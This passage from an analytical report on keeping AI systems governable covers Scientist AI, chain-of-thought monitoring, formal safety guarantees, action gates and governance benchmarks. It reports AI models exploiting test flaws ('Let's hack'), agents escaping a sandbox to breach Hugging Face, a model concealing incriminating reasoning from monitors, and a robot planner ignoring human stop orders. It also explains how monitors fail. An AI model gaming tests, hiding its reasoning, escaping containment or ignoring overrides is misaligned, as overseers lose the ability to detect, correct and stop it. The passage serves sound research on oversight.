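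- A perfect version of the predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over its whole period of use. Many answers that each pass the check could still add up to a serious risk.
- Staying silent is the cautious option.

Withholding an answer is not always the cautious choice. If a benefits agency's system withholds its answer on a claim, a tenant may wait another month for rent money, so the agency would need caseworkers to take over. Such delays can harm claimants even if every answer the system releases is accurate, though LawZero said when it announced the paper that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

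The theorem also measures danger by the honest posterior's probabilities, so even a perfect predictor would miss a hazard that left no sign in the training data, and the guardrail would let it through. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Testers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm the claim.

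The paper offers a fallback argument for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the honest posterior, and the system would then be as safe as a perfect predictor behind the same guardrail. This argument needs fewer assumptions, but it supports few conclusions about real models, which all have limited training budgets.

### Whether goals could appear anyway

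Many researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to develop instrumental goals, and predicting accurately could itself be a goal that produces them. For example, a system that controlled an emergency fund could forecast the fund's balance very well. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training never rewards gaining such control, because the developer calculates the system's error on a fixed set of old data, and more influence would not reduce that error.

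Training might also accidentally produce a network that plans internally towards some goal and hides it. The paper argues that such a network would have two options, both risky for it. It could let the plan show in the explainer's statements, where an auditor might see it, or it could keep making coordinated errors, which training penalises. However, the paper acknowledges that a network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words. Getting at those beliefs is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, which the paper claims only to reduce. The argument is a good reason to expect less pressure towards hidden goals than in an agent trained on rewards, but only experiments can show how much less.

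Another worry is that the scaffold, the code around the predictor, could become the agent. The paper largely concedes this. A scaffold may call an untrusted agent and use the predictor to check its proposals, which can make the whole system agentic even though the predictor isn't. The claimed advantage is that the goals would be in readable code instead of in the weights. This works well if the code contains the plan. If the code only passes along whatever an opaque agent suggests, an auditor who reads every line will learn what the system is allowed to do, but not why the agent suggests what it does. The paper leaves the safety of such scaffolds to future research, along with misuse and interactions between several predictors.

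Accuracy on unfamiliar questions is a more practical problem. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would consist of claims, so the predictor would have few confirmed facts to learn from about what "X is true" means for, say, a tenant's reasons for leaving a job. The proposed answer is that one fact often explains many claims. If a tenant, her employer and her bank all report that her wages stopped, the simplest explanation is that they did. The predictor is expected to learn this pattern and apply it in new fields, but the proposal presents this as a premise that developers would have to test.

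They also want the predictor to decline to answer when it is unsure, which requires a reliable measure of its uncertainty. Under the paper's guarantee, confident mistakes become rare on the questions people typically ask as training continues, but the predictor could still give a confident wrong answer to an unusual question.

### The pressure on tools to become agents

Even if a predictor worked perfectly, people might prefer to use agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI that only advises people will be less useful than AI that acts.

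One pressure to turn tools into agents is economic. A tool has to wait for a person, which makes it slower and more expensive than an agent that does the same work. If caseworkers accept 99% of a tool's recommendations, a manager with a long backlog will be tempted to let the software send the decisions itself.

Branwen's other reason is that learning to act makes a system more intelligent. A good thinker has to choose what to look up, which calculation to try next and which examples to learn from. These are all actions, and a system can learn to choose them well through reinforcement learning. Events since 2016 fit this argument fairly well. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning that rewards useful chains of thought, and the industry has moved heavily towards agents.

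Bengio and colleagues respond by separating the predictor, whose predictions must stay honest, from the outer code that acts. The outer code can search databases, run simulations and execute programs, and the predictor can use what they return. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether the prediction improves, not by what happens in the world afterwards. The safety argument would no longer apply if the predictor itself were trained through interaction and feedback on the results.

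This is a reasonable answer to the claim about intelligence, though nobody has shown that a predictor built under these restrictions can keep up with autonomous agents. It doesn't answer the economic claim, because a company could still gain by loosening the guardrail or training the predictor on customers' reactions. Competition between developers would push it to do so unless a law or a large buyer prevented it. Buyers may insist on human approval for a while, since few of the large companies that PYMNTS surveyed would let agents act independently, but that preference can weaken as a tool builds up a good record.

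Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids some of this pressure because customers can keep their agents. But in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Somebody would therefore have to pay to train a second model on the scale of the leading ones, and to keep improving it as the agents improved.

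### What LawZero has built so far

As of late 2026, LawZero doesn't appear to have published any results from a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It sets requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but doesn't provide a finished method.

The organisation has money and computing power to try. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The government funding, which should pay for a larger research team and dedicated computing in Canada, is evidence of political interest rather than technical progress.

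The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. This first product may differ from the system described in the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor shouldn't start from a pretrained language model, because that model would already have learned to imitate people. But TRT World reported at LawZero's launch that the organization planned to use open-source models in training. A guardrail built that way might work well, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

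The paper suggests gathering some evidence by retraining an existing language model on data that separates claims from facts, then checking whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than before. Testers could also ask the model whether people say something is true and, separately, whether it is true, then rephrase or translate each question to see whether the answers change. If the model gave the same answer to both questions even for popular myths, it would still be imitating people, and there would be little basis for the rest of the design.

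## Systems whose reasoning can be read or whose actions can be verified

LawZero's planned guardrail relies on a model's estimate of harm. Other researchers would rather not depend on an estimate. Some want people to be able to read how an AI system reached a decision, and others want to guarantee that the system can't exceed set limits, whatever it decides.

A system can have either property without the other. Suppose the benefits agency's agent writes out its reasoning in plain English but can send letters without approval. A caseworker could learn why it wrongly refused a tenant, but only after the letter was sent. If software instead holds every refusal until a caseworker approves it, the caseworker may still not know why the agent recommended it.

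### Reading a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The effort to protect this ability largely began with Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

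Monitors can read some of a model's reasoning because of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each fragment of text up through a fixed number of layers, and nothing flows back down. To use a result from the top layers in further computation, the model has to write it out as text and read it again. On a task with enough sequential steps, the model therefore needs its chain of thought as working memory. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Monitors can use this habit too, but it is less dependable because further training could change it.

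Models could in principle give their words private meanings, but Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text strongly inclines them to use language as people do. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Reading the reasoning also helped investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

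However, a readable explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. The agency's agent could write that a tenant's income is over the limit when it refused her because the file was long. One test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the decision changes. If a caseworker edits it to say that her income is below the limit and the agent still refuses, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which another language model scores the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

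Reasoning that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would have to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The reasoning would have to stay readable, and the model would have to be unable to do anything catastrophic without writing its reasoning down. Nobody yet has an established way to show either.

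### How training preserves or erodes it

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a grader scores only the final answer, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. If the grader also scores the reasoning, a model that writes "refusing this claim is quicker" loses points, and training may remove the sentence without changing the behaviour.

The same pressure can arise indirectly. The same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, so training a model to give agreeable answers can also make its reasoning more agreeable. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks may, over many runs, end up selecting models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Even without this pressure, a lot of reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because a correct answer earns the same reward however unreadable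 the steps are.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it accidentally let automated graders read the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitorability, but presents evidence that monitorability was not damaged in these cases. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis.

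Rewarding good reasoning steps might make a model much better behaved, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability in exchange. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision with the developer, which also benefits from a faster or cheaper model.

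### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The less control a model has over its reasoning, the harder it is for the model to hide anything there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, said that monitorability had decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

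Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, which it sometimes did. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the count alone doesn't show whether Astra behaved better or its chain of thought was less informative. When a model becomes harder to monitor, a developer that relies on monitors to measure alignment has weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

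Astra also uses a different architecture, a "looped" transformer, for part of the model. In this design, text fragments pass through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Each pass does some reasoning, but the intermediate results are numbers that people can't read. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If this held for the largest models, a developer that kept the ordinary design would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

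Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The published results don't show how much the looping contributed to Astra's decline, and the only evidence for the limit so far is OpenAI's own statement. If that statement is accurate, OpenAI gave up some efficiency to keep its model easier to oversee, which is a small example of a development choice that helps make AI governable.

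Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Under a standard, competitors would share the burden of keeping reasoning readable.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

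### Models that people can read directly

A chain of thought accompanies a decision and may not show its real cause, whereas the readable part of an interpretable model makes the decision. The benefits agency's points formula, for example, might give a claim three points if the claimant's income changed by more than a fifth between payslips, two if the tenancy agreement is unsigned, and two if the rent doesn't match the bank statement. Any claim with four or more points would go to a caseworker. A claimant with five points could see which two conditions produced them and dispute either one.

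The formula can combine only a few conditions in simple ways. A neural network might learn that an unsigned agreement matters only for certain kinds of tenancy, and a formula with enough conditions to match the network would be too long to read. The accuracy the agency would lose depends on the task. The loss may be small if the decision depends on a dozen meaningful inputs, such as income and rent, but the formula is no use for handwritten letters. The agency can measure the loss by running both models on the same past claims.

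Researchers also try to make opaque models readable after training through mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that it would need further breakthroughs before people could reliably use it to oversee agents. Developers can already use cruder signals from inside a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. Such a classifier can flag a suspicious pattern, but it doesn't give a claimant a reason for a decision.

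An organisation can have a readable model for a simple decision, but for complex work it has to settle for partial evidence about an opaque one. Some researchers therefore concentrate instead on what a system can do.

### A guarantee in three parts

The most ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Engineers hold aircraft and nuclear power stations to stricter standards, and the paper's 17 authors want developers of dangerous AI systems to supply a comparable, quantified guarantee. It would have three parts:

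- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The benefits agency might specify that the chance of a wrongful refusal leading to an eviction must stay below one in 100,000 for each claim. The world model would have to cover how long tenants can go without payment before landlords act, and how often an appeal succeeds in time. The verifier would then have to prove that the agent stays within the limit on every claim it could receive. The agent itself could remain opaque, because the proof concerns its actions.

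The strength of the guarantee depends on the kind of world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Possible version at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | The agent on its own |
| 1 | An opaque simulator trained on data | A neural network that predicts evictions |
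| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, which people test against their own | Software that learns why evictions happen, compared with published housing research |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts fully audit | The same, with housing specialists checking every assumed cause |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | None is plausible |
| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | Software that never releases a refusal without a caseworker's approval |

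The rule in the last row is easier to prove than it looks. Whether a letter has an approval attached is a fact about the software, so a programmer who knows nothing about tenants can prove that no letter is sent without one. But a rule of this kind can't cover evictions or any other consequence outside the software.

Specifications also vary in how hard they are to write. Engineers routinely write them for robots that must avoid collisions, but nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people want in every situation. Even "never give harmful advice" is very hard to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it.

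One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the model inside such a system might be impossible for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that readability and accuracy may conflict when the world model has to include human behaviour. They suggest listing things people might do, without predicting which, and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A list long enough to make the proof trustworthy could rule out almost every useful action.

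A proof therefore holds only for its world model, and small errors add up. If the model has a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, the chance that a proven guarantee actually holds for *n* steps is at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With 36,000 claims a year and a one-in-100,000 chance of error on each, this bound is about 70%. At one in a million, it is about 96%. If a new law let landlords evict tenants after two weeks instead of two months, the proof would no longer protect anyone, even though it would still be mathematically valid.

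The paper is a research agenda and does not present a complete system, although ARIA, the British government research funder where Dalrymple worked, had a programme on the approach. Guarantees are well established for narrow software but remain speculative for general agents that deal with people.

### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) aims for a guarantee that doesn't require a model of the world. The paper distinguishes what a system can do from what its governance covers. Abilities that governance doesn't cover are risks, and McCann calls rules about abilities the system lacks "theater". For example, if an agency filters only its AI agent's emails, the agent's ability to send data out through a web browser is uncovered.

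McCann's case against filtering relies on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953. In plain terms, no algorithm can take any computer program whatsoever and always answer correctly whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents write and run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python, which can express any computation.
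2. A policy such as "never disclose a tenant's bank details" is about what a program does, and some programs comply while others don't.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can sort all such programs correctly.
4. Any filter that judges behaviour will therefore miss some violations, block some harmless programs, or both.
5. A guarantee has to come from the system's architecture.

In the architecture McCann proposes, programs can only compute and produce structured requests, such as "send letter, type: refusal, claim: 1042". A single gate checks whether the requester has permission, records the decision and carries out the action or refuses it. The gate never has to predict what a program will do, because it checks only the form of the request, and a computer can always complete that check. Romanchuk and Bondar's gatekeeper needed a complete list of channels to the outside world. McCann tries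 to avoid needing one by giving programs no commands that reach outside.

The weak part of the argument is the step from undecidability to unavoidable risk. A checker can refuse every program that it can't prove safe. This blocks some harmless programs but lets no violation through, and an agency may well accept that trade-off. Filters that look at one proposed action at a time don't have to predict a whole program either. McCann recognises this and says they fail instead because nobody can define "harmful" or "private" exactly in ordinary language. This is a good reason, but it has nothing to do with Rice's theorem. It also applies to his own gate, which can confirm that the agent is allowed to send a letter but not that the letter is fair.

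Undecidability in general matters even less for restricted systems, as McCann partly concedes. If the agency's agent can choose only from fixed actions, a computer can in principle check every sequence. McCann objects that there would be too many, up to *M*^(*NK*) for *N* tools with *M* possible settings over *K* steps. For three tools, ten settings and five steps, that is a million billion. But an agent that calls one tool at a time has only 30 options at each step, or about 24 million sequences in total, which an ordinary computer can check. Tighter limits would reduce that number further.

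McCann also criticises monitoring. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways a system can act, there is a 63% chance that it misses at least one of 100 independent actions. An agent that pursues a score might find the gap more often than chance, although an unmonitored action isn't necessarily harmful. He argues more broadly that people can't control a system by observing it unless they can also intervene.

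OpenAI's experience suggests that late intervention can still be useful. The company replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI built the monitoring after the attack, so the replay is a favourable test. In September, the monitoring flagged a new escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. At the benefits agency, an alert that came half an hour late would still leave time to stop an eviction that takes weeks, but it would be too late to recall a letter.

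*The Two Boundaries* is an unreviewed preprint, and McCann works for Mashin, a company that has built a system of this kind. He reports 454 computer-checked theorems in a companion paper. They can establish that the design has the stated properties, but not that the hardware and the software underneath behave as the design assumes. Still, the practical advice to separate requesting an action from performing it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and operating systems and databases have long worked this way.

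He adds that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding, because nobody can add the separation to them as another layer. This supports the claim that early design decisions affect governability, but the decision concerns the scaffolding, not the training, so a software company could rebuild its scaffolding around the same model.

### An experiment with tighter limits

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested limits on an AI model's actions in working business software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. The model could propose only actions that the software defined in advance, each with required fields, a permission rule and a check on the data. The software itself then carried out the action.

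The bounded version had three protections. It hid actions that the current user wasn't allowed to take, checked each request before running it, and held sensitive or multi-step work until a person approved it. The "unconstrained" version had none of these, though the software's own permission checks stayed on. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted the same 25 tasks once each. Many of the tasks were deliberately awkward, such as changing "John's" phone number when three clients were called John.

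| | Manual work | Unconstrained AI | Bounded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 25 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Average time for a routine action | 81 seconds | about 4.5 seconds | about 6 seconds |

Both unsafe actions changed the wrong client's record. The software's permission checks couldn't catch them, because the user was allowed to edit clients and the data was in the right format. McCann's gate has the same limit. The bounded version avoided the mistake by listing the matching clients and asking which one the user meant.

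The bounded version did better mainly because it gave the model more useful information. When a user asked for a new client without giving contact details, the bounded version reported that the email address and phone number were missing, and the model asked for them. The unconstrained version reported only that it had failed to create the client, and the model guessed until its third attempt worked. Tasks with several steps all failed without the approval stage. Sohail and Haider think the pause for approval gave the model an orderly sequence to follow, which is plausible, but software that ran the steps one at a time might have done the same.

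Less freedom therefore doesn't explain the whole result. Clearer error messages would probably help an unconstrained agent too. The bounded version also had human help on eight tasks and the unconstrained version on none, so part of the difference came from that help. Sohail and Haider switched off all three protections together, so they can't tell which one mattered most.

The evidence is also thin. The researchers tested their own system, with one attempt per task, and took the manual timings from industry figures. They argue that some protections need no repeated tests, because code that hides a forbidden action will hide it every time. If the code has no bugs, that is fair for the permission filter, which worked in all three of its tests. But the check on incomplete requests, which they put in the same category, stopped only two of four such requests, although the system completed all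 four tasks safely. Still, the experiment is some evidence against the assumption that limits on an agent must make it less useful. The benefit could be smaller for a stronger model, which would make fewer mistakes even without the limits.

### A bad rule, faithfully enforced

A gate enforces whatever policy it has, and McCann states that this includes policies that are "wrong, incomplete, or harmful". Sohail and Haider encountered a mild version of this problem when one of their action definitions lacked default values for some fields. The software rejected five valid updates in a row until somebody corrected the definition.

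Bad rules can do far more damage in public services. The Australian system that unlawfully cancelled income support applied out-of-date rules, and a gate that enforced those rules perfectly would have made the unlawful cancellations more consistent. Such a gate would also enforce the director's order to delay every claim from one district.

But an explicit rule is easier to find than a tendency encoded in a model's weights. If the gate's policy includes a rule to hold claims from one district, an auditor can read that rule, and a claimant's lawyer can show it to a court. This works only if the agency has to disclose the policy, as the secrecy around the sentencing software COMPAS shows. The agency could require disclosure in its contract with the supplier, since publishing the gate's rules wouldn't require publishing the model.

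## Measuring governability and scoring proposals

Even when a system's rules are readable, someone has to test it to find out how often a wrong refusal at the benefits agency goes unnoticed. Researchers have started running such tests on whole systems and on individual models, and others have built a tool that scores written proposals for governing AI. Most of the results come from small tests that people ran on their own designs.

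### What a measure has to specify

Anyone measuring governability has to specify the overseer, the intervention, the time allowed and the system's boundary. For example, an agency could test whether a caseworker (the overseer) can withdraw a wrong refusal (the intervention) before the letters go out at five o'clock (the time allowed). It would also have to decide whether the system includes only the software or also the caseworkers' habits.

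Changing any of these can change the result. A caseworker who needs twenty minutes to read a file may succeed if letters go out once a day but will fail if they go out immediately. A court would be too slow in both cases. Ordering a repayment is a different intervention, and a court has months to do it.

A test also needs something to go wrong. If every claim is simple and every document is genuine, even a system that nobody can correct will look fine. So testers usually have to create a problem, for example by withdrawing a permission or ordering the system to stop halfway through a task.

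### Robots in a simulated home

*EmbodiedGovBench* tests whether the software that controls robots can be governed. It covers seven areas: whether a robot stays within its permissions, detects when conditions get worse, recovers safely from faults, follows the right policy in a new setting, handles software upgrades, responds to human orders and keeps adequate records.

In one example, a robot has to bring a mug it can't see to the table. The mug might be in a cabinet, which the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open. One robot opens the cabinet without approval, while another asks first and gets approval 1.2 seconds later. Both deliver the mug, so they would score equally on an ordinary test.

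The researchers ran four planners through 125 scenarios in a household simulator, 25 for each of five types of problem. The first planner aimed only to complete tasks, the second wrote its own code, and the third chose whichever action seemed most feasible. The fourth was the first planner with a governance filter added. The overall score is the average of the four scores below it.

| | Task-only | Code-writing | Feasibility-based | With governance filter |
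|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall governance score | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Permissions | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Recovery | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upgrades | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Accountability | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Tasks completed | 90% | 88% | 90% | 70% |

The first three planners completed almost the same share of tasks but differed considerably in governance, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. The filtered planner's high score is less informative because its filter closely matches what the benchmark measures. The filter checks permissions and versions, detects changed conditions, limits recovery attempts and keeps a log. The same researchers also wrote the policy tables that define correct behaviour. Two of the other planners were simplified imitations of published designs.

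The average hides serious failures. The feasibility-based planner scored 0.72 overall, though it neither noticed nor obeyed any of the human override requests. Its response time to those requests is listed as zero, the best possible value, apparently because it never responded. Rost's institutional framework avoids this problem by treating each of its conditions as necessary. A buyer should set a minimum score for each area, so that a high recovery score can't make up for ignoring an order to stop.

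The filtered planner completed fewer tasks than the task-only planner, but some of that gap is misleading. Nearly half of it comes from the override scenarios, where a person might tell the robot to stop, and a robot that obeys doesn't finish its task.

All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, and the researchers concede that those scenarios were too easy. They didn't test new policy settings or fleets of robots. The paper is also inconsistent in places, such as when it gives the code-writing planner's rate of detecting changed conditions as 40% in one passage and 88% in another. The planners' ranking stayed the same under three sets of weights, but nobody has shown that a higher score leads to fewer incidents in real use. The researchers say showing this would take long-term comparisons with incident records.

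### Counting silent errors

A simpler measure is the number of silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that take effect without anyone being warned. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, a preprint by the independent researcher Mamadou Seck, counts them in 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. The right decision could be to overturn the refusal, uphold it, approve part of the treatment or send the case back because of a procedural fault.

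Seck's system, Cognitive Core, gathers evidence, checks the rules and reaches a decision. It then generates arguments against that decision, and a final step determines how much human review the case needs. Some decisions go ahead subject to a 10% spot check, while others need a person's approval first. He compared it with two standard ways of prompting a language model. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, and Plan-and-Solve writes a plan before answering. All three had the same documents.

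The paper's totals don't match its own case-by-case results:

| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as stated | 10 of 11 (91%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Correct, counted case by case | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Silent errors, as stated | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Silent errors, counted case by case | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The corrected figures don't change the ranking, and Cognitive Core sent both of its wrong answers to a person. But the comparison favors Cognitive Core. The two prompted systems seem to have had no way to request review, so any error they made would be silent. A fairer test would have let them refer a case to a person. Seck also chose the cases to expose the kinds of failure his design addresses.

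A silent-error count is useful only alongside the share of cases the system flags, because any system can avoid silent errors by flagging everything. In the case-by-case results, Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 appeals for a person to review. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the share could be lower in ordinary work. If the share were the same at the benefits agency, caseworkers would still have to review about 23,000 of the 36,000 claims a year.

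Flagging an error also doesn't correct it. In one appeal, a patient met the criteria for treatment at one level of the spine but not at another, so the right answer was partial approval. Cognitive Core reached that answer, but its further reasoning led it to change the decision to full approval. It then failed its own challenge again and sent the case for review. A careful reviewer might restore the first answer, but one who approves whatever the software suggests would approve the full treatment by mistake.

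### How many clean cases are enough

Zero silent errors in 11 cases is weak evidence that silent errors are rare. If the true silent-error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

For 11 cases, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 27% and the exact calculation gives 24%, so Cognitive Core's result is compatible with a silent error in almost one case out of four. Only the four appeals that went ahead without waiting for a person could have produced a silent error, and the upper bound for decisions of that kind is 53%.

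The agency would need about 300 clean cases to support the conclusion that the rate is below 1%, or about 470 cases in total if one of them had a silent error. Even a 1% rate could mean 360 silent errors a year across 36,000 claims. To support the conclusion that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 clean cases.

These cases have to be a random sample of the agency's real claims. Three hundred simple claims from students would show little about how the model handles claims from self-employed people. If experienced staff take half an hour to decide each claim again, 300 claims take 150 hours, or about a month of one caseworker's time. The agency would have to repeat the work after each change to the model, so frequent updates could make it impractical to show that the error rate is low.

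### Whether governability is fixed in the model

Testing would be easier if governability were a stable property of each model, because a developer could measure it once for all customers. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* claims that whether a model gives a warning before an error depends on its pretraining, and that light retraining can't add the warning later. It also claims that larger models aren't necessarily better. If this were right, a deployer would have to choose a governable model at the start, which would strongly support the argument that development decides governability.

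The evidence comes from six models, but three couldn't follow the test instructions reliably enough to evaluate. The other three were Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all small by current standards. As a model writes, its internal state changes with each token. The test measures how sharply the direction of that change shifts when a prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A sudden rise in this measurement counts as a warning.

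In the main example, the model has to double 8, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps so far, for an expected answer of 36. A misleading version of the prompt redefines "step" and leads the model to answer 48. Phi-3-mini showed a warning 57 tokens before it settled on 48. On ordinary hardware, that would give a monitor between one and two seconds to react. The other two models showed no warning.

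This is an odd error, because the prompt tells the model to count the steps that way. The paper says that silent failures arise in normal use, but its main example tests how a model reacts to misleading instructions. An agent that misreads a payslip could behave quite differently.

The warning was also unreliable. It appeared when Phi-3-mini always output its most likely next token, but in only 17 of 50 runs when the model sampled tokens with some randomness, as many products do. The paper concludes that governability depends on the model and its settings together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining determines it.

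The evidence for pretraining is even weaker. It comes from comparing Phi-3-mini with a Mistral model and two lightly retrained versions of it. The measure below is the peak internal disturbance on another arithmetic problem.

| Model | Prompt towards right answer | Prompt towards wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2.31 | 156.54 | 67.72 |
| Mistral | 111.34 | 144.42 | 1.30 |
| Mistral retrained on conversations | 2.26 | 2.22 | 0.98 |
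| Mistral retrained on mathematics | 105.38 | 113.98 | 1.08 |

The paper emphasises that the ratio differs 52-fold between Phi-3-mini and Mistral but hardly changes with retraining. However, the Phi-3-mini model tested had received instruction training after pretraining and the Mistral model had not, so the difference could come from either stage. Nobody retrained Phi-3-mini, so the experiment can't show whether retraining would remove its warning.

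The ratio also hides a large effect. Retraining on conversations cut Mistral's disturbance from 111 to about 2 on the right-answer prompt and from 144 to about 2 on the wrong-answer prompt, but the ratio stayed near 1 because both values fell together. Light retraining can therefore change what the test measures, although it didn't produce a warning in this case.

In a follow-up paper on seven models, *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window*, Ruddell (2026) reports that only Phi-3-mini gave a usable warning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed the reverse pattern, with less disturbance before a wrong answer. This is some evidence that size alone doesn't produce a warning, but the models also differ in developer, data and training, so it can't establish what scaling up a given model would do. None of the models gave a warning in 72 tests of invented facts. Invented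 facts are probably a more common problem for an office than misleading definitions of "step".

Ruddell is more cautious in the second paper. He says the 57-token window applies to one model, task and configuration, and he leaves open whether the finding generalises. He wrote both papers alone and works at SnailSafe.ai, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. The repetitions he reports, two months apart and on different hardware, appear to be his own. He also found that incompatible software versions could make the Phi-3-mini readings unreliable.

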